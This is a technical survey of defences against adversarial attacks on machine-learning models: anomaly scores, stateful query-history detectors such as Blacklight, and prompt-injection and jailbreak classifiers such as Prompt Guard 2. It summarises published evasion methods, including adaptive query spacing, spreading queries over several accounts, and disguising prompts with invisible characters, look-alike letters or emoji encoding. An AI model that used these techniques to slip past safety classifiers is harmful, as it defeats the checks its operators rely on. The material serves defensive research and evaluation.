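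Real traffic would rarely consist entirely of attacks. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and one picture in ten adversarial, USAD caught 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. With one in 20 adversarial, it caught 15% of the smaller batches and 40% of the larger ones. With one in 100, it flagged batches only slightly more often than it flagged clean ones, at every size tested.

Bigger batches have limited benefit because the reference set stayed at 100 pictures. With n reference pictures and m new ones, the test's strength depends on nm/(n + m), which rises only from 33 to 91 as the batch grows from 50 to 1,000. If the share of attacks in the batch halves, this value must be roughly four times as large for the test to detect them as reliably. The test is therefore very unlikely to detect one altered picture among hundreds of unaltered ones.

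An alert from USAD also applies to the whole batch. The service can rank the pictures by how much each contributed, but the false-alarm guarantee does not cover the ranking. The test suits monitoring better than blocking, and it requires access to the guarded model's features. Looking for anomalies in one customer's series of requests is a different technique, with separate evidence.

### When normal data scores as strange

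An anomaly score can also fail without an attacker. In August 2026, Wisell and Sekeh compared nine anomaly detectors on everyday photographs and on microscope images of bowel tissue. Each detector used the same image model and had to tell familiar kinds of picture from unfamiliar ones. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors as a percentage, where 50 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Everyday photographs against unfamiliar plants and animals | Familiar tissue against unfamiliar tissue |
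|---|---|---|
| Energy (overall strength of the class scores) | 98.5 | 43.6 |
| Concept matching (similarity to the class names) | 97.7 | 31.2 |
| Highest class probability | 87.9 | 29.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.1 | 79.6 |

Concept matching was the best detector on the photographs, with a nearly perfect score, but a buyer who chose it for that reason would have done worse than chance on tissue. There, it rated a familiar image as stranger than an unfamiliar one more than two times in three. The Mahalanobis distance held up better, but it scored only 53.5 on a third set of tissue images, and none of the nine detectors did much better on that set.

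Wisell and Sekeh's remedy is to measure each detector on labelled examples from the place where it will work. If its AUROC there, on a scale from 0 to 1, is A, its weight in the combined score is

w = max(0, 2A − 1)

A detector scoring 0.80 gets a weight of 0.60, and one scoring 0.31 gets zero. On one tissue set, this weighting raised the combined score of all nine detectors from 68.6 to 78.7. The full system also uses language models to decide which detectors to run, but choosing at random with the same weights worked just as well, so the gain came from the labelled examples.

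This requirement is awkward for a screening service. The outliers in this study were unfamiliar pictures that nobody had crafted to deceive. To calibrate its detectors against attacks, a company would need examples of attacks, but anomaly detection was attractive mainly because it didn't require them. The next attack may also look nothing like those examples.

An attacker can produce the same reversal deliberately. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) describes an attack on a detector that finds defects in photographs of manufactured goods by measuring each patch's distance from its nearest match in a few normal pictures. Changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 made normal items look defective and defective ones look normal. The attacker knew the detector's internals. Khan and Krawczyk recovered much of the lost accuracy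 by shifting the picture slightly several times and training a small network to clean up its features. When a neural network supplies the features, an attacker can target the anomaly score as readily as a classifier's label.

### What an alert can mean

A high anomaly score shows only that an input is unlike the reference data. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, where their detector responds to natural disturbances as well as to attacks. The detector, built for tasks such as driving, has the model give its answer as a redundant code and raises an alarm when parts of the code contradict one another. They chose this design partly because attacked models are often overconfident, so alarms triggered by low confidence can miss attacks.

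A car may need to be careful in both cases, but a screening service has to respond differently to an attack, an unusual customer, and a change in its overall traffic.

| Cause of the alert | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A request with a garbled suffix | Block it and look for related requests |
| Unusual customer | An engineer who pastes in a page of part numbers | Let the request through |
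| Changed traffic | A shop opens in Poland, or a hospital replaces its scanner | Collect new reference data and reset the threshold |

The score alone cannot separate the first two rows. A page of part numbers and a garbled suffix may have the same perplexity, so a person or another check has to look at the request itself. False positives also tend to fall on the same people. The engineer will set off the filter every week, while most other people never will, so a product can have a low average false-positive rate and still be nearly useless to a few of its users.

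When traffic changes, scores rise across many unrelated customers at once, sometimes only slightly. Zhijian Zhou and colleagues ran the two halves of USAD on a newer collection of clean photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The noise comparison flagged 7.8% of batches and the spread comparison 9.8%, although both were set to flag 5%. After the researchers raised the thresholds until only 1% of those batches caused an alarm, more than 99% of attacked batches were still detected at a budget of 4/255. But the researchers knew the new photographs were harmless. A company whose scores drift upwards has to establish that the new traffic is harmless before adjusting the detector. If it adds attacks to its reference data, the detector will treat similar attacks as normal from then on.

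## Detecting an attack from a user's history of queries

An attacker who sees only a model's answers can't calculate which small change to a picture will do the most damage, as someone who knows the model's parameters can. They have to find it by trial and error, submitting many very similar pictures. Query-history detection looks for these similar pictures instead of scoring each one alone.

### Why the search leaves a trail

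Suppose a model gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a panda. The attacker adds faint random noise and asks again. If the answer drops to 88%, the noise helped a little, and if it rises to 91%, the noise hurt. After n such trials, the attacker can estimate the most damaging direction:

direction ≈ (1/nσ) × Σ (ℓ(x + σδᵢ) − ℓ(x)) δᵢ

Here x is the current picture, δᵢ is the i-th noise pattern, σ is its strength and ℓ is the loss. The estimate weights each pattern by how much it raised the loss. The noise has to be faint because the estimate holds only close to x. The attacker then changes the picture slightly in the estimated direction and repeats the process, so nearly every request is close to several earlier ones.

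Some services return only a label, so most small changes to a picture don't change the answer, and the attacker has to work near the point where the label flips. A version of the NES attack for this case submits many noisy copies of a trial picture and uses the share that get the wanted label in place of the missing score. By default, it tests four trial pictures with 50 copies each, so one short step takes 200 requests. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports that this method needed 325,200 requests on average to make one adversarial example from a CIFAR-10 photograph. The boundary attack, which moves along the edge between two labels, needed about 14,700.

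The two checks Avendano proposed for HiddenLayer look for this trail by flagging batches of nearly identical images and short distances between one sender's inputs. HiddenLayer keeps its actual methods secret, so academic detectors are the best public evidence of how well the idea works.

### Fingerprint, store, compare

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe a structure that these detectors share:

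1. The detector turns each new request into a fingerprint, a compact summary that should change little when the picture changes little.
2. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier requests and finds the nearest one, or the nearest few.
3. It adds the new fingerprint to the store.
4. If the similarity passes a threshold, the service rejects the request or bans the account. Otherwise the guarded model answers as usual.

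Chen and colleagues' detector stores each account's queries separately. A small neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained the network to give similar numbers to a picture and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, because such copies are far apart when compared pixel by pixel. The detector averages the distances from a new picture to the 50 nearest earlier ones from the same account and raises an alert if the average is too small. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, arriving in random order, would cause a false alarm.

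Both unmodified attacks eventually succeeded every time, but NES set off 6,377 alerts and the boundary attack set off 288, or about one alert for every 51 requests. The detector needs 50 stored pictures before it can judge another, and it can empty the store after an alert, so it was raising alerts about as often as its design allows. If the service closes an account at each alert, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture.

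Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by disguising each query, a tactic they call query blinding. Changing the brightness at random let NES succeed 55% of the time, with 264 alerts per success. The best disguise came from a neural network trained to produce varied copies of an image that kept its label. It succeeded 76% of the time and caused 97 alerts. The trained fingerprint made this attack easier to detect, since the same attack caused only 12 alerts against a version of the detector that used plain pixel distance.

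An attacker with a single account could instead wait for old requests to expire. If the service kept requests for 100 hours, waiting that long after each of 97 alerts would take more than a year.

### Blacklight's shared store

Counting alerts per account only helps if accounts are hard to get. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed in *Blacklight* that an attacker could open as many accounts as necessary. Their detector therefore compares each request with those from every account. It rejects suspicious requests without banning anyone, so an honest user who sets it off loses only the answer to that request.

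Comparing each picture with millions of others is slow, so Blacklight gives each one a fingerprint that a computer can look up almost instantly. It rounds the picture's brightness values coarsely, puts them in one long row and slides a short window along it. A hash function turns the contents of each window into a number that looks random but is always the same for identical windows. Blacklight keeps the 50 highest-ranking hashes as the fingerprint and flags a picture that shares more than 25 of them with any earlier picture.

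A toy example uses pictures of eight pixels, windows of three pixels and a fingerprint of three hashes. The first picture has the values 12, 60, 130, 135, 210, 220, 90 and 48. Dividing each by 50 and dropping the remainder gives 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 1, 0. This row has six windows, from (0, 1, 2) to (4, 1, 0), with invented hashes of 17, 83, 45, 91, 62 and 28. The fingerprint is the largest three, 91, 83 and 62. The table compares three later pictures with this one, again using invented hashes.

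| Later picture | Brightness values | After rounding | Fingerprint | Matches | Pixel distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered | 14, 58, 133, 132, 212, 217, 93, 52 | 0 1 2 2 4 4 1 1 | 91, 83, 62 | 3 | 8 |
| Shifted by one place | 48, 12, 60, 130, 135, 210, 220, 90 | 0 0 1 2 2 4 4 1 | 91, 83, 62 | 3 | 181 |
| Unrelated | 200, 180, 75, 20, 25, 110, 160, 240 | 4 3 1 0 0 2 3 4 | 88, 77, 70 | 0 | 393 |

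With a threshold of two matches, the detector flags the first two pictures and passes the third. Rounding erased seven of the eight changes in the altered picture. The eighth moved a value from 48 to 52, across a rounding boundary, but changed only the last window. In a CIFAR-10 picture, one such crossing affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows. The shifted picture is far from the first in pixel distance, but most of its windows are the same.

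The service mixes a secret random value into the hash function, so an attacker cannot work out which windows the fingerprint will include. Blacklight looks up earlier pictures directly by the hashes they share with a new one, so it can check a request against 100,000 others in a few milliseconds.

Huiying Li and colleagues compared the two detectors on CIFAR-10. They let the attacker continue after each rejection, for up to 100,000 requests.

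| Attack | Requests flagged, Chen and colleagues | Requests flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, Chen and colleagues | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison puts the older detector at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues designed it to close accounts. It starts afresh after each alert, so it flags about one request in 50, and losing one answer in 50 barely slows an attacker. Blacklight withheld nearly all the answers, and no attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 or the study's three other image datasets. Its false-positive rate was below 0.1%.

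In tests where attackers disguised their queries with added noise, rotation, shifting and zooming, some attacks still found an adversarial example, but Blacklight detected all of those attacks. An attacker could also pause after each rejection until the service cleared its store. If the service did this daily, the fastest attack would take about three years.

### How attackers restored their success

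Attackers can learn from a rejection, because it means that a request was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues built attacks that first use rejections to learn how different two requests must be, then space the requests in their search by that amount. Unlike random disguises, this makes the requests no more different than they need to be to avoid detection.

The study applied the method to six standard attacks. All six had failed every time against Blacklight in their ordinary form. The adaptive versions succeeded 81% to 99% of the time on CIFAR-10, 38% to 100% on ImageNet, and 73% to 100% on a collection of celebrity faces. A detector for malware did no better, and three attacks succeeded against it every time. An operator has to plan for the best attack available, and for every detector and dataset in the study, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more.

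Attacks needed more requests to evade Blacklight. On CIFAR-10, NES took about 1,500, compared with roughly 900 against an unprotected model. But Feng and colleagues put the cost of the extra requests at only $1 to $18 on commercial services. Making Blacklight stricter didn't stop the attacks. One change raised its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

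Feng and colleagues beat Chen and colleagues' detector with a simpler method. They ran a quick test to confirm that it banned accounts, then spread ordinary attacks over several accounts. The attacks needed between two and 21 accounts, far fewer than the hundreds in the 2019 tests, mainly because they finished in about 70 to 1,100 requests and each new account allows roughly 50 before an alert. Some attacks also had an easier goal, since any wrong label counted as a success.

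A service could hide its rejections by returning a plausible wrong label. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, using attackers and defenders that both improved through trial and error. Without receiving any rejection notices, their two attacks beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 98% and 78% of the time. Against a defender that learned at the same time, the attacks succeeded 5% and 23% of the time in the runs that went worst for the defender. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed.

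*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each request to the most similar earlier one and examines the shape of the resulting graph. Legitimate requests form scattered clumps, while an attack forms a tree, because the attacker sends a burst of noisy copies of one picture, moves to a new version of it and sends another burst. The tree can still appear when the attacker keeps each request just different enough from its nearest neighbour to pass a similarity check. Feng and colleagues' method succeeded about 4% of the time against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight. The detector's false-positive rate was 0.04%.

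*AdvQDet* (2024) instead improves the fingerprint, by training an image model to give nearly the same fingerprint to every altered version of a picture. Averaged over seven attacks, it detected 97% of attacks within three requests and 99% within five. It also held up against adaptive attacks, including one aimed at the image model that produces the fingerprint. The results for the tree detector are harder to interpret, because Shaofei Li and colleagues tested it with two adaptive strategies that predate it, query blinding and Feng and colleagues' method. Blacklight also looked unbeatable until someone designed an attack to exploit its weaknesses.

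### Honest requests that look alike

A looser definition of "similar" catches more attacks but also more honest requests. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study this with a simple model. In its one-dimensional form, each request is a single number. The detector rounds it to the nearest whole number and flags it if an earlier request rounded to the same one. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation β. The detection rate then has a ceiling:

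detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false-positive rate)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so the first bracket is the probability that the noise exceeds half a unit. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can catch at most 95% of attack requests when β is 0.25, 69% when it is 0.5 and 39% when it is 1. Raising the false-positive rate to 10% increases the maximum only slightly when β is 0.5, from 69% to 71%.

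Spreading requests out also has a drawback for the attacker, because more distant trials give a poorer estimate of the best direction. Hooda and colleagues confirmed both effects on real pictures, using the fingerprints of Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA. Wider noise made attack requests harder to catch at any given false-positive rate, but following the resulting estimate did less damage to the model's answer. The adaptive attacks succeed because some distance is often large enough to escape detection but small enough to be informative.

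Some customers' honest requests look more alike than others'. Blacklight's low false-positive rate comes from benchmark collections, where two photographs rarely show the same scene. A security camera, however, sends almost the same picture all day. Payment records can be just as repetitive, since thousands of people pay the same monthly subscription price. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tested Blacklight on 100 series of successive camera frames. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 in the ImageNet test.

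### Adding the order of the model's scores

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed checking how the model's scores change over a series of similar requests. An attacker uses earlier answers to choose each new request, so the score for the original label tends to drift as the attack advances. Images from a fixed camera are also similar to one another, but they expect the scores for these to fluctuate without a trend.

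The first phase collects similar requests, using a fingerprint much like Blacklight's with extra randomness in the rounding. Once a series has at least 15 requests, the second phase takes the model's score for whatever label it gave the first picture and follows that score through the series. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones:

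Q = n(n + 2) × Σ rₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of scores, and rₖ is the correlation between scores k places apart. The tester chooses how many values of k to include in the sum. The detector flags the series if the probability of getting a Q at least this large by chance is below 2.5%. With 15 scores and only neighbouring ones compared, the detector flags the series if the correlation is above about 0.53 or below about −0.53.

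To test the full system, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 requests of an attack among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera frames. The table gives averages over five attacks. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings chosen to maximise its accuracy.

| Detector | Attack requests caught, CIFAR-10 | Honest requests flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack requests caught, ImageNet | Honest requests flagged, ImageNet |
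|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Two-phase detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight involved a trade-off between catching attacks and wrongly flagging the cameras, which the two-phase detector largely avoided. However, Lee and colleagues shuffled the camera frames in this test, which would have removed any natural drift in the frames' scores. In a separate test that kept successive frames in order, the new detector flagged none of the 100 series, but each was only 50 frames long. An honest customer's scores could show a real trend as night falls or a lorry slowly approaches the camera.

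The evidence that the defense stops adaptive attackers is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran Feng and colleagues' method against the first phase alone, on 20 pictures from each collection, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 requests. But in the same test the method also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time with the same two basic attacks. Feng and colleagues' successful attacks had taken a few thousand requests on average, so the limit of 50,000 does not explain the difference. Lee and colleagues may have run a weaker version of the method. They also did not test an attacker who tries to hide the trend in the scores.

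### Shared stores and privacy

Storage costs little. A Blacklight fingerprint holds 50 hashes of 32 bytes, so a million requests take less than 2 GB. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that storing a 100-hour history for a customer who sent 1,800 pictures a minute without stopping would cost the service at most 14 cents a month.

A service can keep a separate store for each account or share one across all accounts. With separate stores, an attacker can divide the search among several accounts, or build the picture with one and send the finished version from another. A shared store prevents both until the service clears it, but it also lets customers find out what others have submitted. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) demonstrates this on a detector with a shared store of fingerprints. An outsider submits a copy of a picture, and a rejection suggests that another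 user has already submitted it. In a test with 1,000 pictures that other users had submitted and 1,000 that they had not, this method classified every picture correctly.

This may not matter much for holiday photographs, but if a service reads medical scans, someone with a copy of a patient's scan could find out that a hospital had recently sent it for analysis. Hashing does not prevent this, because the outsider never has to read the store. Anyone could also submit a widely shared picture first and cause the service to reject it when an honest customer sends it later.

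### Attacks with little or no history

Query-history detection gets weaker as attacks get shorter. Huiying Li and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by removing requests from recorded ones. With ten requests left, Blacklight still detected at least 91% of attacks of three kinds, but only 48% of boundary attacks and 31% of label-only NES attacks. The two-phase detector cannot classify a series until it has 15 similar requests, and attacks on some pictures need far fewer. In Feng and colleagues' tests, an attack that combined random changes with a simple disguise got past Blacklight on a third of CIFAR-10 pictures, after about two requests on average.

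An attacker who builds the adversarial example on a substitute model may need to send the service only one query. The search happens on the attacker's own computer, so the service receives no similar pictures beforehand. Chen and colleagues state that their method cannot detect such attacks, and a better fingerprint would not change that. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their adaptive defence.

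Building the substitute can itself leave a history of queries if the attacker trains it on the guarded model's answers. Hooda and colleagues cite SEAT, a detector for this kind of copying that can force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts. But an attacker who trains the substitute on public data doesn't need to query the guarded model until the attack is ready.

An attacker who doesn't care which picture the model gets wrong can also skip the search. Chen and colleagues' classifier was right 92% of the time, so it would misclassify about one in 13 unaltered photographs.

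They propose defending against offline attacks by training the guarded model on adversarial examples built from other models. They tested this with a substitute model trained on the same pictures as the target, which favours the attacker. Examples made with the fast gradient sign method fooled the unprotected model 74% of the time, and a stronger attack that aimed for one particular wrong label succeeded 19% of the time. This training cut those rates to 14% and 1%, but raised the model's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

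## Trained classifiers for prompt injection and jailbreaks

Most text screens with a published design use a classifier rather than a perplexity filter, which scores how unusual a prompt looks. The classifier is a small language model that its developer has trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which anyone can download, is typical. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) describes two versions, 86M and 22M, named for their millions of parameters. On a data-centre graphics chip, the larger takes about 0.1 seconds to score 512 tokens and the smaller about 0.02 seconds.

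### From tokens to a probability

A classifier of this kind scores a prompt in four steps:

1. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number.
2. The network turns each token into a list of values and repeatedly adjusts it in light of the other tokens.
3. The network condenses the result into a single list, h, which summarises the whole text.
4. A final layer takes a weighted sum of the values in h and converts it into a probability of attack.

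The last step is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A weighted sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives 0.95 and a sum of −5 gives 0.007.

The developer usually starts with a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts its parameters to reduce the average loss on the labelled examples:

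loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The label y is 1 for an attack and 0 for harmless text. An attack that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that scores 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. The classifier can use any pattern that separates the attacks from the harmless examples, because training doesn't define an instruction or specify who may give one. If the word "ignore" appears in many attacks and few harmless prompts, it becomes evidence of an attack.

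Meta's *Prompt Guard* page describes the training data for version 2 as a large corpus of known vulnerabilities. The first Prompt Guard had separate labels for jailbreaks and for instructions planted in third-party data, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Version 2 is narrower and targets only explicit jailbreaking techniques, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, whether they come from a user or a web page. Chennabasappa and colleagues note that these attacks are easier to detect because they follow repetitive patterns. On Meta's private test set, with 1% of harmless English prompts flagged, the larger version 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks, compared with 21.2% for version 1.

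Catching crude attacks is useful. Less motivated attackers tend to use common phrases that are easy to detect, according to *Prompt Guard 86M*, Microsoft's catalogue page for the first version. An attack also has to get past both the detector and the model behind it. Attacks that avoid the common phrases, or spell them in a way the detector does not recognise, are harder to catch.

### Why the size of a change means little

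"Do not send the file" and "Do now send the file" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. "Keep this document to yourself" shares no words with the first sentence but asks for much the same thing. A detector that counted altered letters would rate the reversal as a much smaller change than the paraphrase.

Researchers who work on images avoid this problem by assuming that a small enough change to the pixels doesn't change the correct label. The same assumption isn't safe for text. Programs that search for word substitutions therefore usually try to preserve meaning, for example by choosing synonyms, but a near-synonym can change the request.

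An attack on a language model also need not be an altered version of another input, as the restructuring e-mail that OpenAI reproduced shows. A perturbation budget therefore cannot describe the attacks a text detector should withstand. It matters more whether the detector can recognise the words and whether anything in them is suspicious.

### Disguised spelling

*SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, attributes the success of disguised text to a gap between what a detector inspects and what the guarded model can read. Large models can often interpret misspellings, look-alike letters and encoded text that a small classifier trained mostly on plain English may not recognize.

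Disguising an input works partly by changing its tokens. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) gives the example of a three-word database command, which a tokeniser turns into the numbers 29366, 10911 and 4160. Replacing the two spaces with invisible characters produces five tokens, and only the first matches the original. A detector that has learned to flag the first sequence may not flag the second.

The broken-up tokens can also reveal the disguise. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes filtering such prompts by their average number of characters per token. Both versions of the database command have 16 characters, but the disguised one averages 3.2 characters per token instead of 5.3.

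*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields, on disguised versions of 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks. Twelve techniques altered the characters, for instance by replacing letters with digits, adding accents, inserting invisible characters or reversing the text. Eight programs changed words, mostly by replacing or misspelling those that most influenced the detector.

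The table gives average miss rates. Two of the detectors handle only one kind of attack.

| Detector | Injections, undisguised | Injections, altered characters | Injections, word-level changes | Jailbreaks, altered characters | Jailbreaks, word-level changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 41% | 72% | 63% | 60% | 13% |
| Meta Prompt Guard, first version | 0.2% | 70% | 3% | 73% | 13% |
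| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 95% | 51% | 24% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | 68% | – | – |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | 1% | 88% | 15% | 92% | 36% |
| Nvidia NeMo Guard | – | – | – | 73% | 65% |

Altering characters usually evaded the detectors more often than word-level changes did, and it requires little skill. Hiding the text in codes attached to an emoji evaded every detector every time, while randomly deleting letters worked only 27% of the time for injections and 8% for jailbreaks. For the two Protect AI models, word-level changes were the more effective way to disguise injections. Version 2 withstood most character changes but missed 68% of injections after word-level changes.

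The figures for undisguised injections are not directly comparable with the rest because they match a set of 650 attacks, from which Hackett and colleagues later removed 174 jailbreaks to leave the 476 injections. Prompt Shields missed 267 of the 650 attacks. If all 267 were among the 476 injections, it missed 56% of the injections before any disguise, and the word-level changes added only about seven percentage points. Altered characters had a much clearer effect on Meta's detector, since it had caught all but one of the 650 undisguised attacks.

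Hackett and colleagues counted an altered prompt as a success whenever it got past the detector, whether or not it still worked as an attack. They did some checks of whether altered prompts still worked, but call for more rigorous ones. In one published example, a program replaced "sensitive" with "specific" in a request for a patient's information, which removed much of what made the request an attack.

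Four of the five authors work at Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems and so has an interest in showing that defences fail. The results are also old, since testing had ended by April 2025, when the team made its final disclosures to vendors.

Meta released Prompt Guard 2 at the end of that month, with a change to its tokenisation intended to resist split words and inserted spaces. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) later tested several detectors on 405 attacks disguised with digits, look-alike letters or invisible characters. Protect AI v2 caught 91% of these and 86% of the attacks in the ordinary test set, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 32% and 37% respectively. The disguises reduced Prompt Guard 2's detection rate only slightly, but it missed most of the attacks in both sets.

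That 37% is far below the 97.5% Meta reported. Shire and Kim used the detector's default threshold, and their attacks included attempts to extract confidential text and to mislead the model with false context. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to detect explicit jailbreaks, so many of these attacks may fall outside its intended scope.

Shire and Kim also trained their own detectors on attacks with the same kinds of disguise, and the best caught 99%. Even a simple model that gives weights to single words and word pairs caught 97%. Detectors can evidently learn known disguises easily, but this test did not include unfamiliar ones. It also did not include Prompt Shields, so it doesn't show whether the 2025 figures for Microsoft's service still hold.

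### Undoing the disguise

The standard repair is character normalisation, which converts text to a plain form before the detector scores it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which concerns a detector of AI-written text, lists the steps in order:

1. Replace look-alike letters, such as Cyrillic and Greek ones, using a table of equivalents.
2. Convert curly quotation marks, long dashes and similar typography to plain characters.
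3. Separate accents from their letters and delete the accents.
4. Delete invisible formatting characters.
5. Reduce repeated spaces to one.

Suppose someone writes "invoice" with a Cyrillic "о", an accent on the second "i" and an invisible character after the "v". Step 1 replaces the Cyrillic letter, step 3 removes the accent and step 4 deletes the invisible character, so the detector receives "invoice" in ordinary letters. The look-alikes need their own table because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, treats the Cyrillic and Latin letters as unrelated.

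*DeBERTa-ConPara* reports better results from normalising only the text being screened. Normalising the training data as well removed the disguised examples the detector would otherwise have learned from.

*Baszta* (2026) measured the benefit of normalisation on a Polish classifier for harmful language. Six kinds of alteration to the text changed 8.7% of the classifier's verdicts, and normalisation reduced this to 3.0%. It completely reversed the effect of look-alike letters. However, the researchers were undoing alterations they had made themselves, so the test does not show how well normalisation would work against an attacker who invents new ones.

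Scanners also need to decode encoded text to detect instructions hidden in it. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, describes a scanner that caught look-alike, invisible and full-width characters but needed an extra decoding step to detect instructions in Base64 or URL encoding. Because an attacker can encode text more than once, the study proposes decoding it repeatedly until nothing changes and scanning the result at each stage, but it did not test this.

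Normalisation can damage legitimate text. Removing accents turns the Polish word "sąd" (court) into "sad" (orchard), and replacing Cyrillic letters garbles Russian. A screening service can limit the damage by normalising only the detector's copy and sending the original to the guarded model.

That arrangement fails if the attacker writes the whole instruction in invisible characters. Normalisation deletes the instruction from the detector's copy, so the detector misses it, but the guarded model still receives it in the original. The service has to decode the hidden characters, send the model the cleaned copy, or treat their presence as suspicious.

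### Attacks in ordinary words

Normalisation doesn't help against attacks that are already spelled correctly. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) measured how much the simplest kind of detector, a list of text patterns, depends on an attack's wording. The patterns in Munirathinam's open-source tool caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections without such words.

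A trained classifier could in principle do better because it is not limited to fixed phrases. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, June 2026) tested Protect AI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard collection, then kept that threshold for five test sets, which the study calls shifts. Four contained attacks, and the fifth contained harmless prompts with suspicious-sounding words.

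The first column of miss rates covers attacks from the same collection that was used to set the thresholds. The next two cover instructions planted in e-mails and tables. Some of these instructions inserted scams or misinformation, and others changed the form of the answer, for example by having the model translate or encode it.

| Detector | Direct injections | Planted scams or misinformation | Planted hijacks | Jailbreaks |
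|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 55% | 65% | 69% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53% | 22% | 69% | 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 84% | 90% | 97% | 8% |

The three detectors' miss rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.97. All three did well on jailbreaks, which are close to what their makers built them to catch, but none did well on hijacks.

Biswas also measured how sure the detectors were when they missed an attack:

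S = (1/|M|) × Σ (1 − pᵢ)

M is the set of missed attacks, and pᵢ is the attack probability that the detector assigned to attack i. S was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every case with enough misses to measure, so the detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless.

Part of this result follows from the thresholds, as Biswas acknowledges. They were only 0.004, 0.021 and 0.028, and a missed attack by definition scores below the threshold, so S could not have been lower than 0.972. But the average scores of the missed attacks were only about 0.001 to 0.007, so the attacks were not clustered just under the thresholds. A company that sent borderline cases to a human reviewer would therefore not catch them.

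Resetting the threshold would not have made Protect AI v2 accurate. At the frozen threshold, it flagged 40% of the harmless documents. When Biswas reset the threshold so that only 1% of them were flagged, the classifier missed at least 98% of the planted attacks.

To find out whether the missed attacks worked, Biswas ran the planted instructions through two small Qwen models with no other defence. About 41% succeeded on one and 43% on the other. For the two larger detectors, the attacks they missed succeeded roughly as often as those they caught, so these detectors were not especially good at stopping the effective attacks. Some of the successes were mild, however. In the category that succeeded most often, an emoji in the model's answer counted as a success.

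### What the detectors respond to

In a further experiment, Biswas varied the wording of instructions and their surroundings separately, giving the detectors harmful and harmless-sounding instructions, both alone and inside a document. The harmless-sounding ones were still attempts to take over the model's answer. The table gives the average attack probability.

| Detector | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document |
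|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 0.226 | 0.086 | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.105 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.056 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.003 |

A command to the reader is more suspicious in the middle of someone's e-mail than in a chat box, where people normally give commands, so the scores should be higher when the command is inside a document. They were lower in five of the six comparisons, and in the sixth the score rose only from 0.001 to 0.005.

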